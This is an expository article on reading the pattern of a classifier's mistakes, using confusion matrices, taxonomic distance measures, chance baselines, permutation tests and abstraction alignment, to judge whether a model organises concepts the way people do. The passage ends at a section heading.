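# Using the structure of a model's confusions to test for human-like conceptual hierarchies

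## What a model's confusions can show that its accuracy cannot

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example by assigning a photograph one name from a list. Most research on classifiers reports how often the name is right, but a smaller body of work studies the errors. Mistaking an oak for a palm is different from mistaking it for a shark. Researchers use the pattern of such mistakes as evidence about how a model organises concepts, particularly whether it groups them the way people do, with oaks among trees and trees among plants.

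A confusion, in this literature, is a wrong answer considered together with the right answer it replaced. The word also covers something less visible, because most classifiers compute more than a single name. A neural network usually produces a raw score $z_i$ for every class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

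A classifier answers with the class it gives the highest probability, but it always gives some probability to the wrong classes too. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that this remaining probability is spread unevenly. A network may give only a tiny probability that a picture of a BMW shows a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot.

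The probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry usable information. Hinton and his co-authors trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one gave for images of handwritten digits, leaving out every image of a 3. The small network could learn about 3s only from the probability that the larger one gave to "3" for images of other digits. It still labelled 98.6% of the 3s in the test correctly after the researchers corrected its bias against that answer, though they chose the size of the correction that worked best on the test itself.

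A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each possible answer, and each cell counts how often the model gave that answer for that class. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and mistakes lie off it. Per-concept accuracy, the share of a concept's examples that the model labels correctly, ignores which wrong answers the model gave.

We need a map of the concepts to call a mistake near or far. A taxonomy is a hierarchy in which each specific concept belongs to a more general one. A knowledge graph is a broader network that can join concepts by any stated relation, while a taxonomy has only "is a kind of" links. WordNet (Miller, 1995) is a lexical database that contains several kinds of relation. It links sugar maple to maple, maple to tree, and tree to plant, but it also links brim to hat because a brim is part of a hat.

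Most of the standard examples come from two image collections. In *ImageNet* (2009), Deng, Dong and colleagues sorted 3.2 million images into 5,247 WordNet concepts. One branch runs from mammal through placental, carnivore, canine, dog and working dog to husky. CIFAR-100, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has a much shallower hierarchy, with 100 classes of 600 small images each in 20 groups of five. The tree group contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow, and the fish group includes shark and trout.

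### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each label 100 pictures of oaks, palms, sharks and trout. Their confusion matrices, side by side, look like this:

| True class | A: oak | A: palm | A: shark | A: trout | B: oak | B: palm | B: shark | B: trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Palm | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
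| Shark | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Trout | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |

Classifiers A and B both have 80% accuracy on every class. When each answer is replaced with its group, tree or fish, A is right on all 400 pictures (100%) and B on 320 (80%). A table of per-concept accuracies could not reveal this difference, because the two confusion matrices have identical diagonals.

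If a classifier spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong classes, a third of them would stay within the group by chance, and group-level accuracy would be about 87%. Classifier B scores lower than that because its mistakes fall on the most closely related class less often than chance would predict. Chance has a smaller effect when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, only 4 of the 99 wrong answers share a group with the right one, so about 4% of evenly spread mistakes would stay within the group.

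Researchers often test a measure on invented classifiers with known error patterns. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) includes a "cautious" one, whose errors move up the taxonomy (labelling an oak "tree", for example), and an "aggressive" one, whose errors move down it. Plain accuracy counts both kinds of error as wrong without distinguishing between them.

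Some researchers go further and grow a tree out of the matrix itself. *Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) does so for a model that recognises gestures from worn sensors. The procedure first divides each row by its total, which gives the rate $M_{uv}$ at which the model answers $v$ when the truth is $u$. It then averages the two directions and converts the result into a distance:

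$$d_{uv} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(M_{uv} + M_{vu})$$

A clustering algorithm joins the closest classes first, then the closest clusters, until everything hangs together.

For classifier A, oak and palm lie 0.8 apart, as do shark and trout, and every other pair lies 1 apart. The clustering algorithm groups oak with palm and shark with trout, which separates the trees from the fish. For classifier B, those two pairs lie 1 apart and every other pair lies 0.9 apart. The algorithm then pairs oak with shark or with trout, depending on how the software breaks ties. Clustering always produces a hierarchy, so its output is evidence that the model has one only if it matches something outside the matrix.

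### From confusions to a hierarchy

The reasoning that leads from a confusion matrix to a claim about concepts has three steps, and each needs an assumption.

1. A model confuses two things more often when it treats them as more similar. This assumes that confusion rises steadily with similarity.
2. Its confusions therefore reveal what it has learned to treat as similar. This assumes that nothing else produces many of them.
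3. Confusions that follow a human taxonomy therefore suggest a human-like hierarchy. This assumes that the taxonomy describes how people organise concepts, and that a model without such a hierarchy would be unlikely to show the same pattern.

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) adds up a model's probabilities along a graph of human concepts. It explicitly assumes that concepts a model often confuses are closer together in the model's abstractions than concepts it separates perfectly. Over many pictures, a model with human abstractions should confuse apples with other fruit more than with motorcycles. *DRAGON* (2026), which presents a classifier for software repositories, reasons less explicitly. It reports that the classifier often labels a "web application" as a "website" or a "server", and takes this as a sign that the classifier's errors stay within related topics.

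Psychologists reasoned this way about people long before anyone applied it to networks. In *Stimulus and response generalization* (1957), Shepard modelled the errors people make when learning a separate response to each of several stimuli. In his model, the probability of confusing two stimuli decays exponentially with the psychological distance between them, so inverting the formula turns error rates into distances. In *Toward a universal law of generalization for psychological science* (1987), he proposed exponential decay as a general law for how readily a response learned to one stimulus carries over to another. Nosofsky (1988) reported data that fitted a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve instead. The difference matters little here because both curves fall steadily with distance, so they rank pairs from most to least similar in the same order, though they give different distances.

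A more important distinction, which Nosofsky credits to Shepard, is between failing to tell two things apart and judging that two plainly different things belong to the same kind. Someone who mistakes a distant oak for a palm has failed to tell them apart, while someone who sees the difference and calls both of them trees has judged them to be the same kind of thing. A hierarchy of concepts concerns judgments of kind, but a classifier forced to choose between "oak" and "palm" mostly gives evidence about what it fails to tell apart. Inferring its concepts from its confusions assumes that the things it mixes up are also the things it would group together.

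Things other than similarity can produce confusions. When *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) appeared, the probability of confusing two stimuli was already a common measure of how similar they are. But people may take *a* for *b* more often than *b* for *a*. The usual explanation was response bias, a preference for certain answers whatever the stimulus. Tversky and Yoav Cohen avoided the need for naming by flashing pairs of block letters at 32 people and asking only whether the two were the same. One letter in each pair was a fixed standard that the person knew in advance. When the standard contained the other letter's strokes, as E contains F, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time, compared with 12.4% when the roles were reversed. So some of the asymmetry belongs to similarity itself, and averaging the two directions, as the sensor study does, discards it.

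A classifier that must pick a name is still open to response bias, which Tversky's experiment was designed to avoid. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, which applies the methods of cognitive psychology to AI models. When GPT-4, an older language model, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but 17% of the time if it was 29. They attribute the gap to "30" being more common in ordinary text. Errors like these depend on how frequent an answer is, so anyone who read the confusion matrix without checking for this would mistake them for evidence of similarity.

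Confusions can also come from faulty labels. A web application may also be a website, and *DRAGON* lists the two as overlapping classes. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) sensibly recommends checking the annotated data when several models keep confusing the same pair, before attributing the errors to the models.

The step from similarity to hierarchy is the weakest of the three. Hinton and his co-authors clustered the classes that a large image network tended to predict together, and one cluster contained tea party, Easter, bridal shower, baby shower and Easter Bunny. These classes are related by occasion, but they don't form a taxonomic category, since the Easter Bunny is not a kind of party. A model can therefore have orderly confusions without a taxonomy behind them. Classifier A's matrix doesn't show that the model has any concept of a tree either,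 because it requires only two pairs of similar classes.

The result also depends on whose hierarchy is used. CIFAR-100 groups mushrooms with fruit and vegetables, though Krizhevsky concedes on his page that they "aren't really fruit or vegetables". It also puts buses in "vehicles 1" and streetcars in "vehicles 2", so mistaking a bus for a streetcar counts as a cross-group error, just as mistaking a bus for a tulip does.

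Even a careful taxonomy leaves out much of what psychologists have found in human categories. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, had 200 students list the attributes of objects at three levels of generality. The students listed few attributes for furniture, many more for chair, and hardly any more for kitchen chair. The researchers called the middle level basic. It is the most general level at which the members of a category still have a lot in common. They had expected oak and trout to be basic too, but for their students the basic level was tree and fish. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch attributed this to how little the students knew about the differences between more specific kinds. All of classifier A's errors fall below the basic level, among distinctions that those students barely drew. However, members of a basic category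 also have similar outlines, so a model that compared only shapes might make the same errors.

Category membership also comes in degrees. People agree closely on how good an example of its category a thing is, and Rosch and Mervis (1975) noted that these ratings predict performance in a number of tasks. A robin is simply a bird, whereas a penguin, in Rosch's example, is "technically" a bird, but a taxonomy places both under the same node. Rosch also found that poorer examples share more attributes with neighbouring categories, so we would expect a model with human-like categories to misclassify penguins as non-birds more often than robins. Scoring against the taxonomy would penalise the model for this. Rosch warned that these findings limit theories of how the mind represents categories without picking one out, since quite different mental formats could produce the same ratings. Similarly,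 a confusion matrix can limit theories of how a model represents categories, but it can't pick one out.

### Why the pattern matters in practice

Some mistakes do more harm than others. Boggust and colleagues contrast a driving system that mistakes a truck for a bus, which may do no harm, with one that mistakes a truck for the sky, an error that has caused real accidents. *Label tree semantic losses for rich multi-class medical image segmentation* (2025) found that a model trained in the standard way on surgical images had trouble separating normal from abnormal tissue, which an overall score does not reveal. That study's label tree puts normal and abnormal tissue in separate top-level groups. A tree sorted by organ would have put them close together, making the same confusion look minor. Taxonomic distance therefore reflects the harm an error does only if whoever designed the tree took that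 harm into account.

The other reason is behaviour on new data. If a model has learned to group lizards with other animals, it has some basis for handling an animal that was not in its training data. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) reports that image networks capture fine similarities, such as those among dog breeds, much better than broad ones, such as what dogs share with fish. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. The researchers then trained several networks further on simulated human similarity judgments. Afterwards the networks did better in 32 of 40 tests of recognising classes from one labelled example each.

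That is decent evidence that relations between concepts affect how a model generalises, though the extra training may have changed other things too. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the networks' internal representations and similarity choices with people's. They did not start from wrong labels, so this is not yet evidence about confusions.

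## Measuring how far a wrong answer lies from the right one

To put a number on a confusion, a researcher needs a taxonomy and a rule for measuring distance in it. Several rules are in common use, and they can disagree about which of two mistakes is worse. This small taxonomy, with 16 classes at the bottom, is enough to work through them:

- living thing
  - plant
    - tree: oak, palm
    - flower: rose, tulip
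  - animal
    - fish: shark, trout, carp, cod, eel, pike, ray, tuna
    - mammal: cat, dog, horse, whale

### Scoring one mistake

Each rule uses the lowest common ancestor (LCA), the most specific concept that includes both the right answer and the model's answer. The LCA of oak and palm is tree, the LCA of oak and rose is plant, and the LCA of oak and shark is living thing.

The simplest rule is to score an answer by the height of the lowest common ancestor (LCA) of the chosen class and the right one. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) defines height as the number of links between a concept and the furthest class beneath it. Calling an oak a palm therefore scores 1, calling it a rose scores 2 and calling it a shark scores 3. A correct answer scores 0.

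Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making Better Mistakes* that height is best read as a logarithmic scale, because the number of classes under an ancestor grows exponentially with its height. If every concept splits in two, an ancestor at height 1 covers two classes and one at height 3 covers eight. A mistake at height 3 therefore scores three times as high as one at height 1, but it is four times as bad when judged by how many classes the model has failed to separate.

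Path length counts the links on the way from one answer to the other:

$$L(y,\hat y)=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{path}(y,\hat y)} w_e$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $\hat y$ is the model's answer, and $w_e$ is the weight of each link, usually 1. Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues note in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (2013) that some researchers give more weight to links near the top. *InformedXRD* (2026), which tests models that infer a crystal's symmetry from X-ray diffraction, sets every weight to 1 so that the score is a whole number, is easy to audit, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how severe an error is.

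In the small taxonomy, path length is twice the height whenever both answers are at the bottom. This no longer holds when the model gives a more general answer. If it labels an oak "tree", the LCA is tree, so the height is 1, the same as for "palm". But the path is one link long instead of two, so path length gives some credit for a vague but true answer. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* argues that distance measures still ignore how much harder it is to be right at a deeper level.

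Wu-Palmer similarity runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for closer answers. It compares the depth of the LCA, counted in links from the top, with the depths of the two answers:

$$\text{WP}(y,\hat y)=\frac{2\,\text{depth}(\text{LCA})}{\text{depth}(y)+\text{depth}(\hat y)}$$

Oak and palm are at depth 3 and their closest common ancestor, tree, is at depth 2, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. Oak and shark score 0 because their only common ancestor is the top of the taxonomy.

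All three rules assume that links are comparable. Shark and trout are as close as oak and palm under any of them, although "fish" covers eight classes here and "tree" only two. Resnik (1995), in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, proposed measuring how much a shared ancestor narrows down the possibilities. The information content of a concept $c$ is

$$\text{IC}(c)=-\log_2 P(c)$$

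where $P(c)$ is the probability that an item falls under $c$. In an example from Jiang and Conrath (1997), in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy*, the similarity of car and bicycle is the information content of vehicle, the most informative class that covers both. Lin similarity scales this by the information in the two answers themselves:

$$\text{Lin}(y,\hat y)=\frac{2\,\text{IC}(\text{LCA})}{\text{IC}(y)+\text{IC}(\hat y)}$$

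If all 16 classes are equally likely, each carries 4 bits of information, tree carries 3, plant 2, fish 1 and living thing 0. The rules then give these scores:

| Right answer | Given answer | LCA | Height | Path length | Wu-Palmer | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Tree | tree | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Oak | Palm | tree | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Oak | Rose | plant | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
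| Oak | Shark | living thing | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Shark | Trout | fish | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Under Lin similarity, mistaking a shark for a trout is a worse error than mistaking an oak for a rose. The other rules rank the two errors in the opposite order.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from real taxonomy in which a model is shown a green treefrog and names a mouse. Both animals are chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, and their Wu-Palmer similarity is 0.17. Their Lin similarity is 0.05, because chordates make up half the taxonomy in this example and sharing the phylum is therefore not very informative. If the model names a toad from another family, the score drops from 0.50 under Wu-Palmer to 0.35 under Lin, while for a different treefrog of the same genus it drops only from 0.83 to 0.75.

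Information content can also give a distance. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, subtract the information in the LCA from the information in the right answer. They treat all classes as equally likely, and in that case the formula simplifies. With $K$ classes in total and $n$ of them under the LCA,

$$\text{IC}(y)-\text{IC}(\text{LCA})=\log_2 K-\log_2\frac{K}{n}=\log_2 n$$

The distance between two classes is the logarithm of the number of classes that their lowest common ancestor (LCA) covers. It is 1 for oak and palm, 2 for oak and rose, 3 for shark and trout, and 4 for oak and shark. The LCA's height only approximates this logarithm, and does so badly when some concepts have many more classes than others.

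It is less clear how much the choice matters in practice. Bertinetto and colleagues tried Jiang and Conrath's distance, which also uses information content, and found no meaningful difference from using height on their image collections.

### Averaging over many answers

A single mistake says little about a model, so researchers average. Let $h_i$ be the height of the LCA for picture $i$, with $h_i=0$ for a correct answer, and suppose a model gets $E$ of $N$ pictures wrong. Mistake severity averages over the wrong answers only, while hierarchical distance averages over all of them:

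$$\text{severity}=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i \qquad\qquad \text{distance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i=\text{severity}\times\frac{E}{N}$$

Each average can mislead, as three invented models show. Model A labels 100 pictures and makes ten errors, five at height 1 and five at height 3. Model B makes the same errors and ten more at height 1. Model C makes six errors, all at height 3.

| Model | Errors at height 1 | Errors at height 3 | Accuracy | Severity | Distance |
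|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 90% | 20/10 = 2.0 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 80% | 30/20 = 1.5 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 94% | 18/6 = 3.0 | 18/100 = 0.18 |

Model B has the better severity even though it gets everything wrong that A gets wrong, and more besides. Karthik and colleagues give the general condition. If a model makes $m$ errors with total height $d$, and we add $n$ errors with total height $d'$, severity falls whenever the new errors are milder on average than the old ones:

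$$\frac{d+d'}{m+n}<\frac{d}{m}\quad\text{whenever}\quad\frac{d'}{n}<\frac{d}{m}$$

The extreme case is a model that always names the nearest wrong class. Shi and colleagues note that such a model would be close to the truth by taxonomic distance but never right. In the small taxonomy, its severity would be 1.0, the lowest possible.

Something similar happens with real models. *Hier-COS* (Sani and Anand, 2025) compares 12 versions of an image network on iNaturalist-19, a collection of photographs of 1,010 species. The version with the lowest severity, 1.99, was right only 37% of the time, while a network with standard training had a severity of 2.23 and was right 71% of the time. Hierarchical distance ranks the two more sensibly, with 0.65 for the standard network and 1.24 for the other.

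Distance has the opposite fault, because a model can score well by making few errors even if those errors are severe. Model C has a lower distance than Model A, although all of Model C's errors cross between plants and animals. Distance is severity multiplied by the error rate, so it mostly follows whichever of the two varies more, usually the error rate. When Bertinetto and colleagues trained one network in eight ways, severity ranged only from 6.58 to 6.98, while the error rate ranged from 32% to 42%. The organisers of the ImageNet competition had dropped their hierarchical ranking years earlier because it ranked entries in the same order as plain accuracy.

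Severity is more relevant to how a model organises concepts, because it describes where errors fall when they happen. But it can improve even if every far-fetched error remains, so it should be reported alongside accuracy. A count of errors at each height is better still, because it would immediately show that A and B make the same five errors at height 3.

Both averages use only the model's first answer. To use more of its ranking, researchers average the height over the $k$ classes it considers most likely:

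$$\text{distance@}k=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}h_{ij}$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the height for the $j$-th answer on picture $i$. If the top three answers for an oak are oak, palm and rose, the score is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. The order rose, palm, oak also scores 1, although its first answer is wrong. Sani and Anand show how far this can go on CIFAR-100. The best possible ranking of 20 answers scores 2.06, and so does the same ranking in reverse, which gets every first answer wrong.

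Even a perfect ranking also scores above zero when $k$ is greater than 1, and its score depends on how many close relatives the correct class has. For an oak, the best five answers are oak, palm, the two flowers and any one animal, which gives (0 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3)/5 = 1.6. For a trout, which has seven fellow fish, the best five answers are trout and any four of those fish, which gives (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8.

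Sani and Anand propose a score that compares the model's whole ranking of classes with the order the taxonomy implies, giving more weight to the top places. It equals 1 for a perfect order and 0 for the reverse. On CIFAR-100, two training methods produced first-choice mistakes of similar severity, 2.33 and 2.24, but scored 0.54 and 0.92 because they ranked the remaining classes very differently.

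Another measure weights each class's distance by the probability the model gives it. If a model classifying an image of an oak gives 0.7 to oak, 0.2 to palm and 0.1 to shark, the expected height is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5. Shi and colleagues define this kind of measure but warn against using it to compare different families of models, because it is sensitive to how sharply peaked a model's probabilities are. In their results, a version of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, made milder first-choice errors than the ImageNet classifier ResNet-18 (6.33 against 6.64) but had a much higher expected distance (9.38 against 7.51).

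### What chance alone would produce

Whether a severity of 2.0 is good or bad depends on the chance baseline, the score that errors would get if they had no relation to the taxonomy. In CIFAR-100's original hierarchy, each class has 99 possible wrong answers. Four are in its own group, at height 1, and the other 95 are at height 2, so random errors would have an average severity of (4 × 1 + 95 × 2)/99, or about 1.96.

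In a less regular taxonomy, the average severity of random errors differs between classes. An oak in the small taxonomy has one wrong answer at height 1, two at height 2 and twelve at height 3, so random errors on oaks have an average severity of 41/15, or 2.73. A trout has seven wrong answers at height 1, four at height 2 and four at height 3, which gives 27/15, or 1.80. A severity of 2.0 is therefore better than chance for oaks but worse than chance for trout.

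Rayeed and colleagues build this correction into their score for questions about birds' features. They subtract the similarity $s_0$ that a random guess would earn on the same question and rescale the rest:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

A perfect answer scores 1, a guess scores 0 on average, and an answer further from the right answer than a typical guess scores below 0. When a wing is blue and the wrong options are purple, green and yellow, "purple" scores 0.35 and "yellow" scores −0.23.

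Random guessing is often too weak a baseline, however, because models don't use all labels equally. Suppose a classifier trained mostly on photographs of fish names a wrong fish at random whenever it fails to recognise something. If it makes one error on each of the 16 classes, its eight errors on fish have height 1, its four on mammals height 2 and its four on plants height 3. The severity is 28/16, or 1.75, whereas errors spread evenly over all the wrong classes would average 2.10. The classifier appears to respect the taxonomy only because it favours fish labels.

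A fairer baseline randomly shuffles the wrong answers among the misclassified pictures, repeating any shuffle that gives a picture its correct label. This preserves how often the classifier gives each wrong label but removes any other pattern in its errors. For the classifier that favors fish, every shuffle has a severity of 1.75, so its choice of labels fully accounts for its score.

The same problem affects accuracy at coarse levels. Half the images in Rayeed and colleagues' taxonomy questions show chordates, so always answering "Chordata" would be right 50% of the time. Three of their 18 models did worse than that. Always giving the most common class, one level below phylum, would be right only 10% of the time. Measured as a share of the possible improvement over these baselines, the models scored 45% on phylum and 49% on class. Their raw accuracy averaged 73% on phylum and 55% on class,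 which makes phylum look much easier for them.

### Testing a whole confusion matrix

A baseline gives an expected score but doesn't say how surprising a departure from it is. A permutation test does. The version for comparing two tables of distances is called the Mantel test, after the statistician Nathan Mantel, and applied to confusions it goes like this:

1. For each pair of classes, average the two confusion rates (how often the model takes the first for the second, and the reverse), and look up the pair's taxonomic distance.
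2. Compute the correlation between confusion rate and distance over all pairs. It is negative if the model mostly confuses close relatives.
3. Shuffle the class names among the places at the bottom of the taxonomy, leaving its shape and the confusion matrix alone, and compute the correlation again.
4. Repeat this many times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles give a correlation at least as low as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

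The shuffle moves whole classes because pairs that share a class are not independent. A hundred classes form 4,950 pairs, and one class that the model handles badly can raise the confusion rate in all 99 of its pairs. An ordinary significance test for a correlation would treat all 4,950 pairs as independent and give a p-value that is far too small.

Small taxonomies can't produce strong results under this test. In the earlier four-class example, a classifier confused oak only with palm and shark only with trout. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four names, 8 keep both pairs together, so the p-value can't fall below one third even when the pattern is perfect. With eight classes in four pairs, the minimum is 1 in 105.

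Karthik and colleagues shuffled class names across the bottom of a taxonomy in the same way, and Bertinetto and colleagues also randomised their taxonomy. However, both groups were comparing training methods and did not compute p-values.

The plain shuffle can also give a false positive when a classifier favours certain labels. The classifier that overpredicts fish favours eight labels, which are all grouped together in the real taxonomy. Of the 12,870 ways to choose eight places out of 16, only one gives a correlation as low as the real one. The test would therefore give a p-value of about 0.0001 for a model that simply predicts fish too often.

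To prevent this, the analyst can first work out how many confusions the totals alone predict. For a true class $u$ and a different answer $v$, the predicted count is

$$\hat n_{uv}=a_u\,b_v$$

with the numbers $a_u$ and $b_v$ chosen so that the predictions add up to the actual number of errors on each class and the actual number of times the model wrongly gave each answer. The test then uses the differences between real and predicted counts. For the fish-loving classifier every difference is zero on average, so there is no pattern left to test.

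This correction can also remove a real pattern. If a model confused all the fish with one another and made no other errors, the totals would again predict the whole matrix and the test would show no effect. The test has power only when errors occur in several parts of the taxonomy.

### How the shape of the taxonomy changes the score

Suppose a biologist splits cod into Atlantic and Pacific cod. This raises the height of "fish" from 1 to 2, so mistaking a shark for a trout now scores 2 instead of 1, even though nothing about the model, sharks or trout has changed. The path between shark and trout is still two links long, and their Wu-Palmer similarity is still 0.67.

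Some researchers count the levels from the right answer up to the LCA instead of using the LCA's height, as Rayeed and colleagues do for severity. This avoids the problem with the cod but makes the score depend on which of the two answers is right. Mistaking an Atlantic cod for a shark scores 2, while mistaking a shark for an Atlantic cod scores 1. When Shi and colleagues measure distance by depth, they offset uneven depth by adding the levels from both answers up to the LCA, which gives the path length.

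Concepts with a single child cause a different distortion. One of Sani and Anand's datasets has 100 kinds of aircraft in a three-level taxonomy, and many of the intermediate concepts contain only one kind, so the nearest wrong answer is at height 1 for 46 kinds, height 2 for 41 and height 3 for 13. If a model erred equally often on every kind and always chose the nearest wrong answer, its severity would be (46 × 1 + 41 × 2 + 13 × 3)/100, or 1.67. The methods they tested scored between 2.00 and 2.53, so the room for improvement is much smaller than a scale from 1 to 3 suggests.

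Severities from different taxonomies are not comparable, even for the same pictures. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (Garg, Sani and Anand, 2022) scored CIFAR-100 on a six-level hierarchy instead of the dataset's original groups. It reports a severity of 2.33 for standard training, which would be impossible on the original hierarchy, where no mistake can score above 2.

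In many real taxonomies, a concept can have several parents, so the taxonomy is not a tree. Suppose we added "sea animal" to the small taxonomy as a second parent of both whale and shark. The path between them would have four links through animal but only two through sea animal. Kosmopoulos and colleagues recommend using the shortest path, which seems reasonable, but then an extra link can shorten the distance between concepts and never lengthen it. A model's confusions will therefore look milder on a densely linked graph than on a sparse one, so the chance baseline has to come from the same graph. The alternative is to cut links until a tree remains, as Bertinetto and colleagues did with WordNet, but then the score depends on which parent each concept keeps.

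Measuring distance in a knowledge graph also requires choosing which links to count. Resnik observes that cars are more closely related to gasoline than to bicycles, but more similar to bicycles. If a graph joined cars to gasoline by a "runs on" link, mistaking a car for gasoline would look like a mild error. *InformedXRD* uses only one type of link in its graph of crystal symmetries for a similar reason, since mixing two types would mean treating different kinds of physical change as the same.

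Finally, the groups themselves may be arbitrary, like the two vehicle groups that separate buses from streetcars in CIFAR-100. A permutation test won't reveal such problems, because it only compares the taxonomy with random arrangements of the same classes, and even a flawed taxonomy usually beats those. A taxonomy quite different from the network's own grouping might beat them too. For example, a network that sorted pictures by the blue water in the background would confuse sharks with trout and hardly ever with oaks, so it would pass the test against the biological taxonomy. Scoring the same confusion matrix against a second taxonomy, based on habitat, could reveal the network's reliance on background, because such a network should also confuse whales with sharks more than with horses.

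## Following a model's uncertainty up a graph of human concepts

Boggust and colleagues' method, abstraction alignment, starts from the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, whereas most scores in the previous section start from the answer it gives. The method adds up these probabilities along a graph of human concepts to find the level at which the model's uncertainty disappears. For example, if a model gives 60% to oak and 20% each to maple and palm, it is uncertain about the species, but the probabilities add up to 100% for "tree".

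### From probabilities to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a graph whose links run from specific concepts to more general ones and never loop back. A concept may have several parents.
2. Match each answer the model can give to a concept in the graph.
3. For one input, give each matched concept the probability of its answer, and give every other concept zero.
4. Work upwards from the bottom, adding the values of each concept's children to its own.

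For CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 20 groups of five classes, the graph has 121 concepts: the 100 classes, the 20 groups and one concept at the top. The value of "flower" is the total probability of orchid, poppy, rose, sunflower and tulip. The top concept always has a value of 1.

Step 4 can count the same probability more than once when a concept has several parents. Boggust and colleagues define a concept's value as the model's probability for that concept or anything beneath it, but their published procedure adds up the values of the concept's children. Suppose whale belongs to both mammal and sea animal, and both of those belong to animal. If a model assigns whale a probability of 1, mammal and sea animal each get a value of 1, so the procedure gives animal a value of 2. CIFAR-100 avoids the problem because each class has only one parent.

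The next step is to measure how widely the probability is spread at each level. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k v_k\ln v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the value of concept $k$ and the sum covers every concept at that level. Entropy is 0 when one concept holds all the probability, and highest when every concept holds the same amount. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and an even split between two concepts comes to 0.69 nats.

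Abstraction match is the average fall in entropy from one level to the next one up, over a set of inputs $D$:

$$M=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\Big[H_i(\text{lower level})-H_i(\text{upper level})\Big]$$

The researchers' software displays the drop in entropy between levels as a percentage of the entropy at the lower level. A high percentage means that most of the model's uncertainty is between members of the same group.

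### Three ways to be 60% sure

Boggust and colleagues show three test images on which a network split its probability roughly 60/20/20. On one of them, all three classes were trees. On another they were shark, whale and dolphin, which CIFAR-100 divides between fish and aquatic mammals. On the last they came from three different groups, including "fruit and vegetables" and "large omnivores and herbivores". If shark has the 60%, the entropies are:

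| Classes sharing the probability | Split over groups | Entropy over classes | Entropy over groups | Match | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trees | 100 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | 60/40 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 29% |
| Three unrelated classes | 60/20/20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |

The network's confidence in its top answer is the same each time, so neither accuracy nor confidence would distinguish these images. The values in the middle row also depend on which animal gets the highest probability. If whale had the 60%, the groups would split 80/20, the entropy would fall to 0.50, and the share removed would rise to 47%.

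Expected height weights each class's taxonomic distance by its probability, but it doesn't measure whether the alternative classes are related to each other. If the image shows a shark and the model assigns 60% to shark, the expected height is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 whether the other 40% goes to whale and dolphin or to two unrelated classes, as long as each is at distance 2 from shark. Abstraction match separates the two cases because whale and dolphin share a group.

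Unlike expected height, abstraction match doesn't use the right answer, so a model that splits its probability between oak, maple and palm gets a perfect match even when the image shows a shark. The score for "people" is an average over images of people, but the formula doesn't require the uncertainty to resolve at "people" rather than at some other group. Reports of a high match should therefore include the model's accuracy at group level.

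The first version of the paper, which Boggust and colleagues released in 2024, had a measure without this gap. It gave the share of class-level errors that disappear at group level:

$$A=\frac{\text{right at group level}-\text{right at class level}}{\text{wrong at class level}}$$

The group-level answer is the group with the highest total probability. For images of maples, oaks, palms, pines and willows, 76% of the network's mistakes went to another tree in the group, compared with about 4% if mistakes were spread evenly. This is strong evidence that when the network misclassifies a tree, it usually picks another tree. The 2025 paper does not include this measure.

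Adding up the probabilities within each group can also change the model's answer. If a model gives 0.4 to shark and 0.3 each to oak and palm, its top class is shark, but its top group is tree, with 0.6. If the image shows an oak, the grouping counts as having resolved the error, although a confusion matrix would record an oak mistaken for a shark. If the image shows a shark, the grouping makes a correct answer wrong.

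### Why any grouping removes some uncertainty

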